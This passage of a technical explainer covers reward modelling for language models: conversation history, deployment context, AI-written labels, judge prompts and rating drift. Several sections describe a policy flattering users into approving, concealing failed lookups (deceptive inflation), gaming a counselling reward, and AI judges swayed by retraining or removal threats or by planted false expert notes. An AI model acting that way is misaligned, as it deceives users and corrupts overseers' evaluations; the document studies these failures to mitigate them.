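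These experiments tested how models write replies, whereas a reward model has to judge them. A model may write a good answer without its earlier replies, but a judge needs those replies to tell whether the answer repeats or contradicts them. When a user writes "the second reference doesn't work", the judge also needs the list of references. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, the judge had the full history even when the models did not.

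The findings suggest that a reward model may not need the assistant's earlier replies word for word. A neutral summary could preserve which references the assistant had given while leaving out its tone and most of its phrasing. The policy would also have less text it could use to influence its later scores. Nobody in these studies tested reward models on such summaries, so a developer should check how often replacing the full replies with a summary changes the ranking of two responses, and why.

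*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) goes further and removes the assistant's earlier replies from part of the reward. It merges everything the user has asked for into a single request, and rewards a reply for being likely under the original model given that request. A second part of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. This approach suits problems whose conditions all come from the user, but it would work much less well for a request to shorten the assistant's last paragraph, because the merged request leaves that paragraph out.

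### When the policy made the history

A policy trained over whole conversations can change the user's mood, and therefore how the user judges later replies. Suppose a user in a neutral mood values a correction at 1 and agreement at 0. Once the policy has agreed with her mistakes, she feels flattered for the rest of the conversation and values a correction at −1 and agreement at 2.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare ways of scoring behaviour when people's standards can change like this. Applied to the example, four ways of scoring give these totals for a policy that always corrects her and one that always agrees:

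| What the score adds up | Two turns: correct / agree | Three turns: correct / agree |
|---|---|---|
| Final turn only, by her standards at that point | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Every turn, by her standards at that turn | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Every turn, by her standards at the end | 2 / 4 | 3 / 6 |
| Every turn, by her initial standards | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

Scoring the final turn given its history favours flattery, because a flattered user is easier to please. Adding up the scores for every turn includes the loss from the first agreement, but with three or more turns the later gains outweigh that loss. Asking the user to judge the entire conversation at the end is even worse, because by then the flattery has changed her and she approves of it.

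Training on fixed histories, one reply at a time, removes the reward for making a user flattered, but the policy can still do so by chance. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy corrects a neutral user 88% of the time. Over ten replies, it has a 72% chance of agreeing at least once, and from then on it agrees more than 99% of the time.

Ordinary comparisons do not show how scores after one history compare with scores after another, so they cannot determine all the numbers in this example. The comparisons would be the same if the flattered user valued correction at −4 and agreement at −1, since these values are also 3 apart. Final-turn scoring would then favour correction, with a score of 1 against −1 for agreement.

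Comparisons between whole conversations can determine the level of the reward, but in most preference data the two conversations differ only in the last reply. In *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues added 31,000 artificial pairs whose quality differs over several turns. At each turn of the worse conversation, the simulated assistant received a secretly altered instruction that made its reply less suitable. They used the reward model trained with these pairs to select replies in new three-turn conversations, and a judge preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a standard reward model. But Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the added pairs, played the user and acted as the judge, so human users might not have noticed the same improvement.

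Whoever judges the whole conversation also brings a standard. A flattered user would approve of the flattery, while an outsider might object to it.

Multi-turn training can fail even when the user doesn't change. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling policy with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. When the policy wrote one reply at a time, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The team hoped that a reward model given the policy's earlier replies would penalise such repetition.

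In one experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Each reply was scored given the conversation so far, and the scores were averaged. The average kept rising during training, while results on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, first improved and then declined. The policy still used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Adding a second language model that looked for overused patterns during training and penalized them helped.

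Scoring by initial standards removes the reward for flattery in the example, but it also ignores changes for the better. If someone starts out wanting only agreement and gradually comes to value honest correction, the policy still earns reward by agreeing. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when the developer learned his preferences.

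They examine eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or can be so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable policy. One of their proposals requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. In the example, if inaction is worth 0, always agreeing passes because it is worth 0 to the neutral user and 2 to the flattered one. Always correcting fails because the flattered user values it at −1. If the neutral user disliked agreement even slightly, both policies would fail.

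A developer therefore has to decide whose standard the reward should reflect. One option is standardisation, which means fitting the reward with the user's state as an input and then scoring every reply as if the user were neutral. This removes the effect of flattery while letting the reward still depend on facts such as kidney disease. It requires labels showing which users in the training data were flattered, and enough comparisons from neutral users in similar conversations.

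### Annotators who saw less than the user or the model

An annotator who reads a transcript may not know what the user meant or whether the advice worked. The annotator and the user may both be unaware of what the policy did between messages, such as which websites it read or which searches failed.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an annotator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. A reward model trained on these choices learns how good the behaviour looks to the annotator, and a policy trained with that reward model learns to make its behaviour look good.

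Suppose the medical assistant looks up drug interactions in a database before it answers. An answer based on a successful lookup is worth 1. If the lookup fails, admitting it is worth 0, and guessing without saying so is worth −1. An annotator who reads an answer with no mention of an error thinks there is an 80% chance that the lookup worked. To the annotator, that answer appears to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is 0.6 more than admitting a failure. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy conceals a failed lookup 77% of the time. If the annotator thought the chance of success was below 50%, admitting the failure would be rated higher.

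Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy wastes effort on making a good impression. Suppose the lookup worked, and the assistant adds a long list of the records it checked. The list lowers the answer's real value from 1 to 0.8 because it takes time to read, but raises its apparent value from 0.6 to 0.8 because it removes the annotator's doubt. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened determines what the annotator sees, any policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

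Developers seldom know what annotators believed, but those who do can sometimes correct for it. If annotators have a belief of 80%, the developer can infer from their choices only a weighted average of the value of a successful lookup and the value of a hidden failure. If other answers leave annotators with a belief of 40%, their choices give a different average, and the developer can solve for both values. If the belief never varies, the developer cannot separate the two values.

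Giving the lookup records to the reward model alone does not help either, because the annotators need them too. If annotators see no sign of a failure, they cannot penalize a response for hiding it, so the reward model cannot learn from their choices that hiding it is bad.

But showing them everything is not always best. *Context Does Matter* (2024) varied how much of a dialogue crowdworkers saw before they rated a reply. They agreed more about whether the reply was relevant when they saw more of the dialogue, but agreed more about whether it was useful when they saw a shorter, focused excerpt. For the woman with kidney disease, an annotation screen could place her first message and any failed lookup next to the two responses, and let the annotator open the rest of the conversation. The dataset should record what the annotator had on screen, so that the developer can tell which parts of the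 history could have affected the choice.

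## Where and for what the response will be used

An annotator who can read the whole conversation may still not know which product the response is for. The question about ibuprofen and lisinopril could come from a hospital's prescribing tool or from a pharmacy's phone app, and the better answer may differ between them. The deployment context has several parts:

- Operator instructions are what the company deploying the assistant has told it to do, usually in a system message, such as "Answer in under 100 words."
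- The audience is whoever will read the response.
- The purpose is what they will do with it. A pharmacist checking a prescription needs a quick verdict, while a lecturer preparing a handout needs the explanation.
- The stakes are the harm that a wrong or misread answer could do.
- The available tools determine what the assistant can look up or do. If it can open the patient's record, the best response may be to check her kidney function first. If it can't, it has to ask her.

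Annotators usually work in a different setting from users. They compare two texts on a plain screen, at their own pace, and do not have to act on either. A nurse on a ward reads one answer between patients and acts on it at once. She might favour the more detailed of two answers by 2 points when rating them at a desk, but by only 0.5 on the ward. A record of her occupation would not capture that difference.

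Annotators who don't know the setting have to guess it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and attribute much of the disagreement to such guesses. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most choices between responses are non-basic, because some further fact could reverse them. One of their examples is a medical question whose best answer depends on whether the user is a doctor.

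### Weighting by each product's audience

Suppose a developer has ratings from equal numbers of clinicians and patients and wants to train policies for two products. Clinicians make up 90% of the hospital tool's users and 10% of the app's. A single pooled reward model favours the detailed answer in both products. If the developer instead fits a reward for each group and averages the two by each product's audience (standardisation with product-specific weights), the products get different rewards:

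| Reward | Gap, detailed minus plain | Policy gives the detailed answer (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, for both products | +0.30 | 65% |
| Hospital tool | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = +1.7 | 97% |
| Patient app | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7 | 20% |

The weights can come from registration records or a short user survey, so launching a third product requires no new ratings. The weights should reflect who asks each kind of question. If clinicians ask most of the app's dosage questions, the clinician weight should be higher for those questions than for the app as a whole.

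This method assumes that a clinician wants the same thing in every product. If clinicians on a busy ward favour the detailed answer by only 0.5, the hospital tool's true gap is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.35, far below the calculated +1.7. Audience weights cannot correct for a difference in purpose, stakes or tools, so the developer needs ratings from the setting of use, or from annotators who know what the setting is.

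### Settling the context before judging

Pitis and colleagues propose judging responses in two steps: first decide which context applies, then decide which response is better in that context. The error in a reward gap then has two sources. Let p(z) be the true probability of context z for a given prompt and Δ(z) the true reward gap in that context. Let p̂(z) and Δ̂(z) be the model's estimates. The error in the overall gap is at most

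Σ p(z) · |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error from misjudging responses in a known context, and the second is the error from misjudging the context.

In the hospital tool, suppose the reward model estimates the clinicians' gap as +1.5 instead of +2, estimates the patients' gap correctly as −1, and is set to weight the two groups equally when 90% of users are clinicians. Its estimate of the overall gap is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = +0.25, which is 1.45 below the true +1.7. The first sum, from the error in the clinicians' gap, is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second, from the wrong weights, is 1.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0. Most of the error comes from not knowing the audience, so finding out who uses the tool would help more than collecting better ratings.

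A more detailed context makes responses easier to judge, but the context itself is harder to work out. An empty context cannot be wrong, but it leaves all the difficulty in the judging step. A context that states which response is best would make judging trivial, but working it out would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie between these extremes, where one description settles many comparisons.

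### Whether reward models use the context they receive

The two-step approach works only if a reward model changes its ranking when the context changes. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, in which every pair of responses comes with two contexts that favour opposite responses. A model that doesn't see the context therefore can't do better than chance. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and the one that covers the economics of the topping is better for a business competition.

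GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which contain over 20,000 combinations of prompt, context and preference. One version states the context as a short criterion, such as a formal tone that emphasises technical aspects, and the other describes the user's situation. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels. The evaluation also used Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset in which the context is a system message. The table shows how often models chose the right response when given the context. Without the context, all four models were within two points of 50%.

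| Model | Short criterion | Described situation | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral reward model, fine-tuned on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

A short criterion nearly states the answer. In real deployments, the context is more often a description of the situation or a system message, which the models used only partly. Fine-tuning helped greatly on RPR, where the training and test data came from the same process. The 11-point gain on system messages is better evidence that the skill carries over to other data.

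One test added context saying that the user wanted examples of how an assistant should not respond, and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with people's recorded votes. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary Mistral reward model still agreed with people 64.8% of the time, down from 77.6% without the instruction. The fine-tuned version agreed 51.8% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

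Having GPT-4 guess the missing context from a Chatbot Arena prompt and its two responses raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, but a context inferred that way is a bad control because it contains the label.

A context that lasts is easier to infer because past choices can help predict new ones. GPT-4 labelled the RPR test set as five invented users would, then wrote a profile of each user from a few of their other choices. The fine-tuned model's average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 76.2% with one written from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. A developer might similarly describe a new product's needs from its first few dozen votes, although real votes would be noisier than GPT-4's.

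Newer reward models also struggle to choose the response whose style suits the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, with a request written to suit each response. For example, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a chatty one suits a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers. When choosing between two responses, the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the suitable one 70.0% of the time. The highest accuracy when choosing among all four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for random choice.

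Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice without changing its meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that was slightly better at choosing the right response from the four, did so in only 16%. Language models wrote the requests and the responses, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the sets by hand, so some of the errors may come from requests that real users would find ambiguous.

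More context isn't always better. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models about 200 statements of a user's values and four of their style preferences. The best model's accuracy was about 75%, up from 42% with none of this information. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with the relevant statements. Still, the gap shows that models had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. An operator's instructions can be just as long, so a developer should test whether a short summary of the product works better than the full instructions.

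### Labels written by AI

Developers often use a language model in place of human annotators. The labelling prompt may ask which response is better without naming a product. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that a neutral prompt is one framing among others, so the labels it produces are not context-free.

The researchers gave five language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between two options. In four framings, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. The fifth, neutral framing contained only the question. The model reasoned briefly before choosing, and the researchers presented the options in both orders. They collected over 1.2 million choices.

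In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of framings, and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the framing also produced a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling temperature (the randomness of the output). Significant differences between framings were only somewhat less common for traits with a factual answer (31%) than for matters of taste (40%).

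The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, such as a life saved in a given region, a gain of money or a nuclear war. Their broad order was similar across framings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. The team also calculated, for each of the five framings, how much of one outcome was worth as much as another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of these five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This overstates the usual change, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates always differ somewhat. The typical difference between two framings was a factor of 1.55.

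Results under the neutral framing were not in the middle of the five. Every model favoured countries of the Global North more under the neutral prompt than it did on average across the five framings. In the second experiment, the neutral framing was the second most divergent, after Reddit.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the framing changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. The effect is the same for a developer using the labels. If every label comes from one prompt, the developer cannot measure the framing's influence from the data, and more labels will not average it out. The developer can have the AI label the same sample of pairs under each product's description, then compare how many choices change with how many change when the prompt is only reworded. If the descriptions change many more choices, the labels should come from the framing in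 which people will use the responses, or from several framings averaged with chosen weights. In either case, the dataset should record the labelling prompt.

No models compared chatbot answers in these experiments, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. The effect is probably smallest when one response in a pair contains a plain factual error.

### Telling a judge what its verdict is for

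The harm that a wrong answer could do to a patient is a good reason to judge the answer more strictly. The consequences of the verdict for the model under evaluation are not. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether they affect AI judges anyway. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The baseline said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The others added one of three consequences:

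- Models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- Models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently removed from use.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues expected the first two consequences to make judges lenient and the third to make them strict, but all three consequences made judges more lenient on average. The paper reports that the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the consequence. Averaging its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

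The effect was larger on borderline responses, which presented harmful information as general knowledge. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment, a 9.8-point drop that the paper highlights. The share of flawed answers to ordinary questions that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe fell further, from 73.8% to 61.3%. But the judges sometimes became stricter. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of refusals to ordinary questions unsafe at baseline and 66.3% when low scores would lead to removal.

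The deployment prompt shifted verdicts by different amounts for different kinds of response, so the shift does not cancel in the reward gap. DeepSeek-R1 labeled borderline responses unsafe 23.7 percentage points more often than good ones at baseline, but only 15.2 points more often under the deployment prompt. A policy trained on the deployment-prompt verdicts would be penalized less for borderline answers relative to good ones.

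A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces under the three altered prompts, so reading the traces would not have revealed the effect. The study did not include a control prompt with an equally long but irrelevant addition, so some of the shift may come from adding any "important context".

Background information about earlier evaluations has a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the models then gave lower scores, by 0.03 to 0.71 points on average. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard this information did not reduce the shift. Developers should leave such details out of the judge's prompt, which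 is easy to do.

### Inputs, separate models and fixed rules

Including the deployment context in the reward model's input suits a developer with many products or frequently changing instructions. What the model learns from one product can then apply to others, and it can score responses for operators absent from its training data. *RewardAnything* (2025) takes this approach, using a written principle as input alongside the prompt and response. For the model to learn to use the context, the training data must include pairs in which the preferred response depends on it. In the data used in *SyRuP* (2026), for example, both responses answer the same request, but the rejected one follows a different system message.

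Before relying on such a model, the developer should swap the hospital tool's description for the app's and check that the ranking reverses where it ought to. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) runs a similar test by reversing the choices in a person's history and counting how often the reward model's prediction changes too.

Training a separate reward model for each product builds in the context, because each model is trained on ratings from only one product. This makes sense for a few stable products with different standards and many ratings each, but it divides the data. With 10,000 ratings of one kind of comparison and opinion evenly split, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02. Dividing those ratings among 20 products raises it to about 0.09 in each, and some products will have no ratings for rarer questions. Pooling ratings within a product also brings back attenuation. The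 hospital tool's own votes would give a gap of +1.51 instead of +1.7. *MiCRo* (2025) is a compromise that learns a mixture of preference models and uses the context to weight them.

If products differ only in their audience, weighting the group rewards is simpler than either option, because the reward model doesn't need a description of the product.

Operators can reasonably choose how long answers are, but some rules, such as warning people with kidney disease about ibuprofen, should be the same in every product. AI companies make a similar distinction in their published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users', and lets developers and users override many of its guidelines. It also contains "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights. Anthropic may give Claude extra guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but these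 should never conflict with the constitution, Anthropic's main statement of how Claude should behave.

A developer can build such rules into the reward by scoring safety and accuracy with a part of the model that never receives the operator's instructions, so no system message can change that score. A second part that does receive those instructions can adjust the total within a fixed bound, as with personal rewards. *HIPO* (2026) instead uses one score for compliance with the system prompt and another for usefulness to the user, and trains the policy under a constraint. Keeping the scores separate lets a developer see when a policy raises one by lowering the other.

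A fixed rule is useful only where the reason for it holds. The rule "Never state a maximum dose" might protect some of the app's users, but it would make the hospital tool useless. The warning about kidney disease is a better candidate for a fixed rule because it is relevant in both products.

### False claims about context

In RPR, the context in the prompt is always the one that determined the label, so training on such data doesn't teach a reward model to doubt the context it is given. In a real product, that context can be false, as when a user pretends to be a nurse or pastes in a document falsely attributed to the operator.

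How far to trust a claim depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let q be the probability that a user who claims to be a clinician is one. For the ibuprofen question, the expected gap is 2q − (1 − q), so the detailed answer is better whenever q is above one third. Now suppose a user asks how to dose a strong sedative. Full instructions are worth 2 more than a cautious answer to a real clinician, but 8 less to anyone else, who could be badly hurt. The expected gap is 2q − 8(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 80%. Over time, q can also fall, because once people learn that claiming to be a nurse gets them fuller answers, more of them will make the claim falsely.

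AI judges can rely on a false claim even when they have the tools to check it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to find out whether another AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it.

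In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two judges reversed their verdicts more often when they had investigated longer. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

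A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. A note in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect of one in the system prompt or a final user message. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them, and they also discarded some helpful corrections.

The safest context therefore comes from sources that neither the user nor the policy can write to, such as the operator's account settings or a verified professional login. The developer can show the reward model an unverified claim, labelled as the user's claim ("the user says she is a nurse"), and include training pairs in which such claims are false. For the sedative question, those pairs should favour the cautious answer unless a login confirms the user's profession.

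## When the rating was made

A verified login can confirm that a user is a nurse, but the reward model may have learned nurses' preferences from choices that are several years old. Datasets often record the time of each choice, but developers usually drop it before training. Time can affect choices in four ways, which call for different treatment.

A rating can become outdated when facts change. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller in June. An annotator who preferred an answer with the old dose in May was right then but would reject it now, although she wanted an accurate answer both times. The reward model should therefore see the date of each rating during training and today's date when scoring. That works only after some people have rated answers about the dose since June. Until then, the developer has to find the older comparisons about the dose and relabel or remove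 them.

The same people's preferences change over time too, which is called preference drift. For example, people who enjoyed long explanations when assistants were new may come to want short answers. The reward should normally follow this drift, so here too the developer scores responses as of today.

Users' standards may rise as models improve, so that an answer they rated 4 out of 5 in 2023 would get only 3 in 2026. A newer answer that is half a point better would then get 3.5, and a reward model fitted to all the ratings would rank it below the older one. The developer should correct for this shift. Side-by-side comparisons do so automatically if stricter standards lower both answers' scores equally. With single ratings, subtracting each month's average would also erase any real improvement in the answers, so the developer needs today's users to re-rate some old answers.

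An annotator's state also changes within a session, as she tires or reads one distressing conversation after another. The reward should not depend on these changes, so the developer can include the time since the session began as an input when training the reward model, then score every response as if the annotator were rested. If ratings from one part of the session are no more trustworthy than those from another, it makes more sense to average the reward over the whole session.

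A change in who does the rating can look like any of these. In the medical example, an even mix of clinicians and patients gives a pooled gap of +0.30 in favour of the detailed answer. If the share of clinicians falls to 30%, the gap becomes −0.19, even though no one's preferences have changed. A developer should therefore look for drift among the same people, or at least within the same group.

### Telling change from noise

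Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked the same people the same questions several times. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose which one in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

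On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This could happen without any change in preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose utilities for the two options differ by a constant 1.39 picks the less preferred option 20% of the time, and someone with a gap of 2.75 does so 6% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also found more reversals on pairs that seemed difficult for a participant, judging by their other choices. They take this as evidence that the reversals are more than random noise, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts it too, since difficult pairs have small gaps.

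The time between answers is a better guide to whether reversals are noise or changes in preference. If they are noise, two answers should differ as often within one session as they do a week apart. Suppose everyone has a gap of 1.39, so that two answers from the same person differ 32% of the time. If a quarter of people reverse their preference between sessions, the rate within a session is still 32%, but answers from different sessions differ 41% of the time, and the extra nine points are due to the changes in preference.

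Keswani and colleagues tested for change over time by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The evidence was stronger for the 153 participants who were least consistent on both measures. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the model's errors for these people increased with the number of questions since training, which noise alone would not cause.

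Even a real change is hard to interpret. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers more reliable, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The study tracked laypeople's views on transplants for only days, so its percentages don't measure how fast preference data on chatbot answers go out of date.

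### Asking again after people have acted

Annotators normally judge advice before anyone has followed it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or homework. When a user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts for new ratings.

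Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale. Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell, but of the five measures, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 23%. The study also had no group that rated twice without an email in between, and an email does not prove that anyone acted on the advice.

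The interviews are more informative. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that it was no longer in force. Another cooked a recipe that had looked useful, found parts of it confusing and needed help from YouTube. Both had learned something about the answer that they could not see at first, but their tastes had not changed. The later rating should therefore replace the earlier one as the training label, rather than count as evidence of preference drift.

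Delayed ratings are hard to turn into comparisons because a user can follow only one of two conflicting pieces of advice, so nobody learns how the other would have worked out. The developer therefore gets ratings of single answers, which depend on how harshly each person rates. These ratings also come only from people who acted on the answer and then replied, and the answer itself can affect who does so. Randomly choosing which answer each user receives, and following up with everyone, would avoid much of the resulting bias.

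### Discounting old comparisons

The simplest way to follow drift is to give old comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this for DPO. The method, non-stationary DPO, assumes that each choice reflects the preferences of its own time, and multiplies the loss on a comparison from period t by

γ^(T − 1 − t)

where T is the number of periods so far and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest period have a weight of 1, those from the period before have a weight of γ, and so on. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The same weights work for a separate reward model.

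With monthly periods and γ = 0.9, a year-old comparison has a weight of 0.9¹² = 0.28. If comparisons arrive at a steady rate, the fit is about as noisy as an unweighted fit to

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) = 19

months of data. A longer record does not raise this limit, because the oldest comparisons have almost no weight.

Lower values of γ make the fitted gap more current but noisier. Suppose the true gap between a detailed and a plain answer falls by 0.02 a month and is now close to zero, and the developer collects 20 such comparisons each month. The weighted average age of the data is γ/(1 − γ) months, so the fitted gap is too high by about 0.02 times that age. The fitted gap's standard error is about 2 divided by the square root of the effective number of comparisons. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

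| Monthly weight γ | Weight after a year | Effective months of data | Error from old data | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 19 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 39 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 1 (five-year record) | 1 | 60 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

The best of these weights is 0.8. With only two comparisons a month, noise matters more and 0.9 does better, with a combined error of 0.37 compared with 0.48 for 0.8. A company with millions of users can therefore discount old ratings faster than a hospital with a few dozen raters.

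The developer does not know the rate of drift, but can choose γ by training on everything up to last month and testing how well the model predicts this month's choices. Testing on pairs drawn at random from the whole record would favour giving old pairs too much weight, since most of the test pairs would be old.

Discounting handles sudden changes poorly. If a new guideline reverses people's choices overnight, γ = 0.9 gives later choices less than half the total weight until the seventh month. A cut-off date for the affected questions works better. Discounting also wastes data when preferences haven't changed. On a five-year record, γ = 0.9 raises the standard error by almost 80%. Keswani and colleagues argue that weighting recent choices more heavily suits genuine changes of preference, while random reversals need methods that tolerate noisy labels.

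### When only some users change

A single discount rate also applies equally to every user. If one user in ten has changed preferences, useful older ratings from the other nine are given less weight too. Even the user who has changed probably still wants some of the same things, such as accurate answers.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting selectively. Its system chooses one of several ready-made responses to show a user and then receives a rating for that response only. A small neural network predicts each rating, and the system tracks how much evidence it has for different combinations of user and response features. In standard methods of this kind, confidence in a combination never falls, so they stop trying alternatives even after a user's taste has changed.

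PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error is larger than that average, it lowers its confidence for the features of the response it just showed and leaves the rest alone. It then shows the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + c · (user's recent error) · (uncertainty about the response)

where c is a constant. For a user whose ratings are easy to predict, the second term almost disappears and the system shows the response with the highest predicted rating. For a user whose ratings have become surprising, it tries responses it is unsure about. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if tastes shift along 5 of the network's 128 feature directions, forgetting everything equally creates about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

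They tested PEARL on PRISM, using 5,011 messages with four rated responses each. PRISM does not follow people's tastes over a long period, so they simulated drift by turning some users' ratings upside down after the initial training. When half of the users changed, the average ratings (on a scale from 0 to 1) were:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Predictions never updated | 0.541 |
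| Sliding window (forgets all old data) | 0.560 |
| Updated predictions, no exploration | 0.601 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best possible choice | 0.875 |

Updating the predictions at all made the largest difference, and selective forgetting added 2.5 points. Without any drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method without exploration scored 0.684, so selective forgetting does little harm when it isn't needed.

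Inverting the ratings is an odd way to simulate drift, though, because it makes a user who liked accurate, helpful answers suddenly prefer the worst ones. Real users would probably change in only one or two respects. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that forgetting should differ between users, but weaker evidence that PEARL can forget a user's preference for long answers while remembering their preference for accurate ones.

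### Inferring a change that nobody stated

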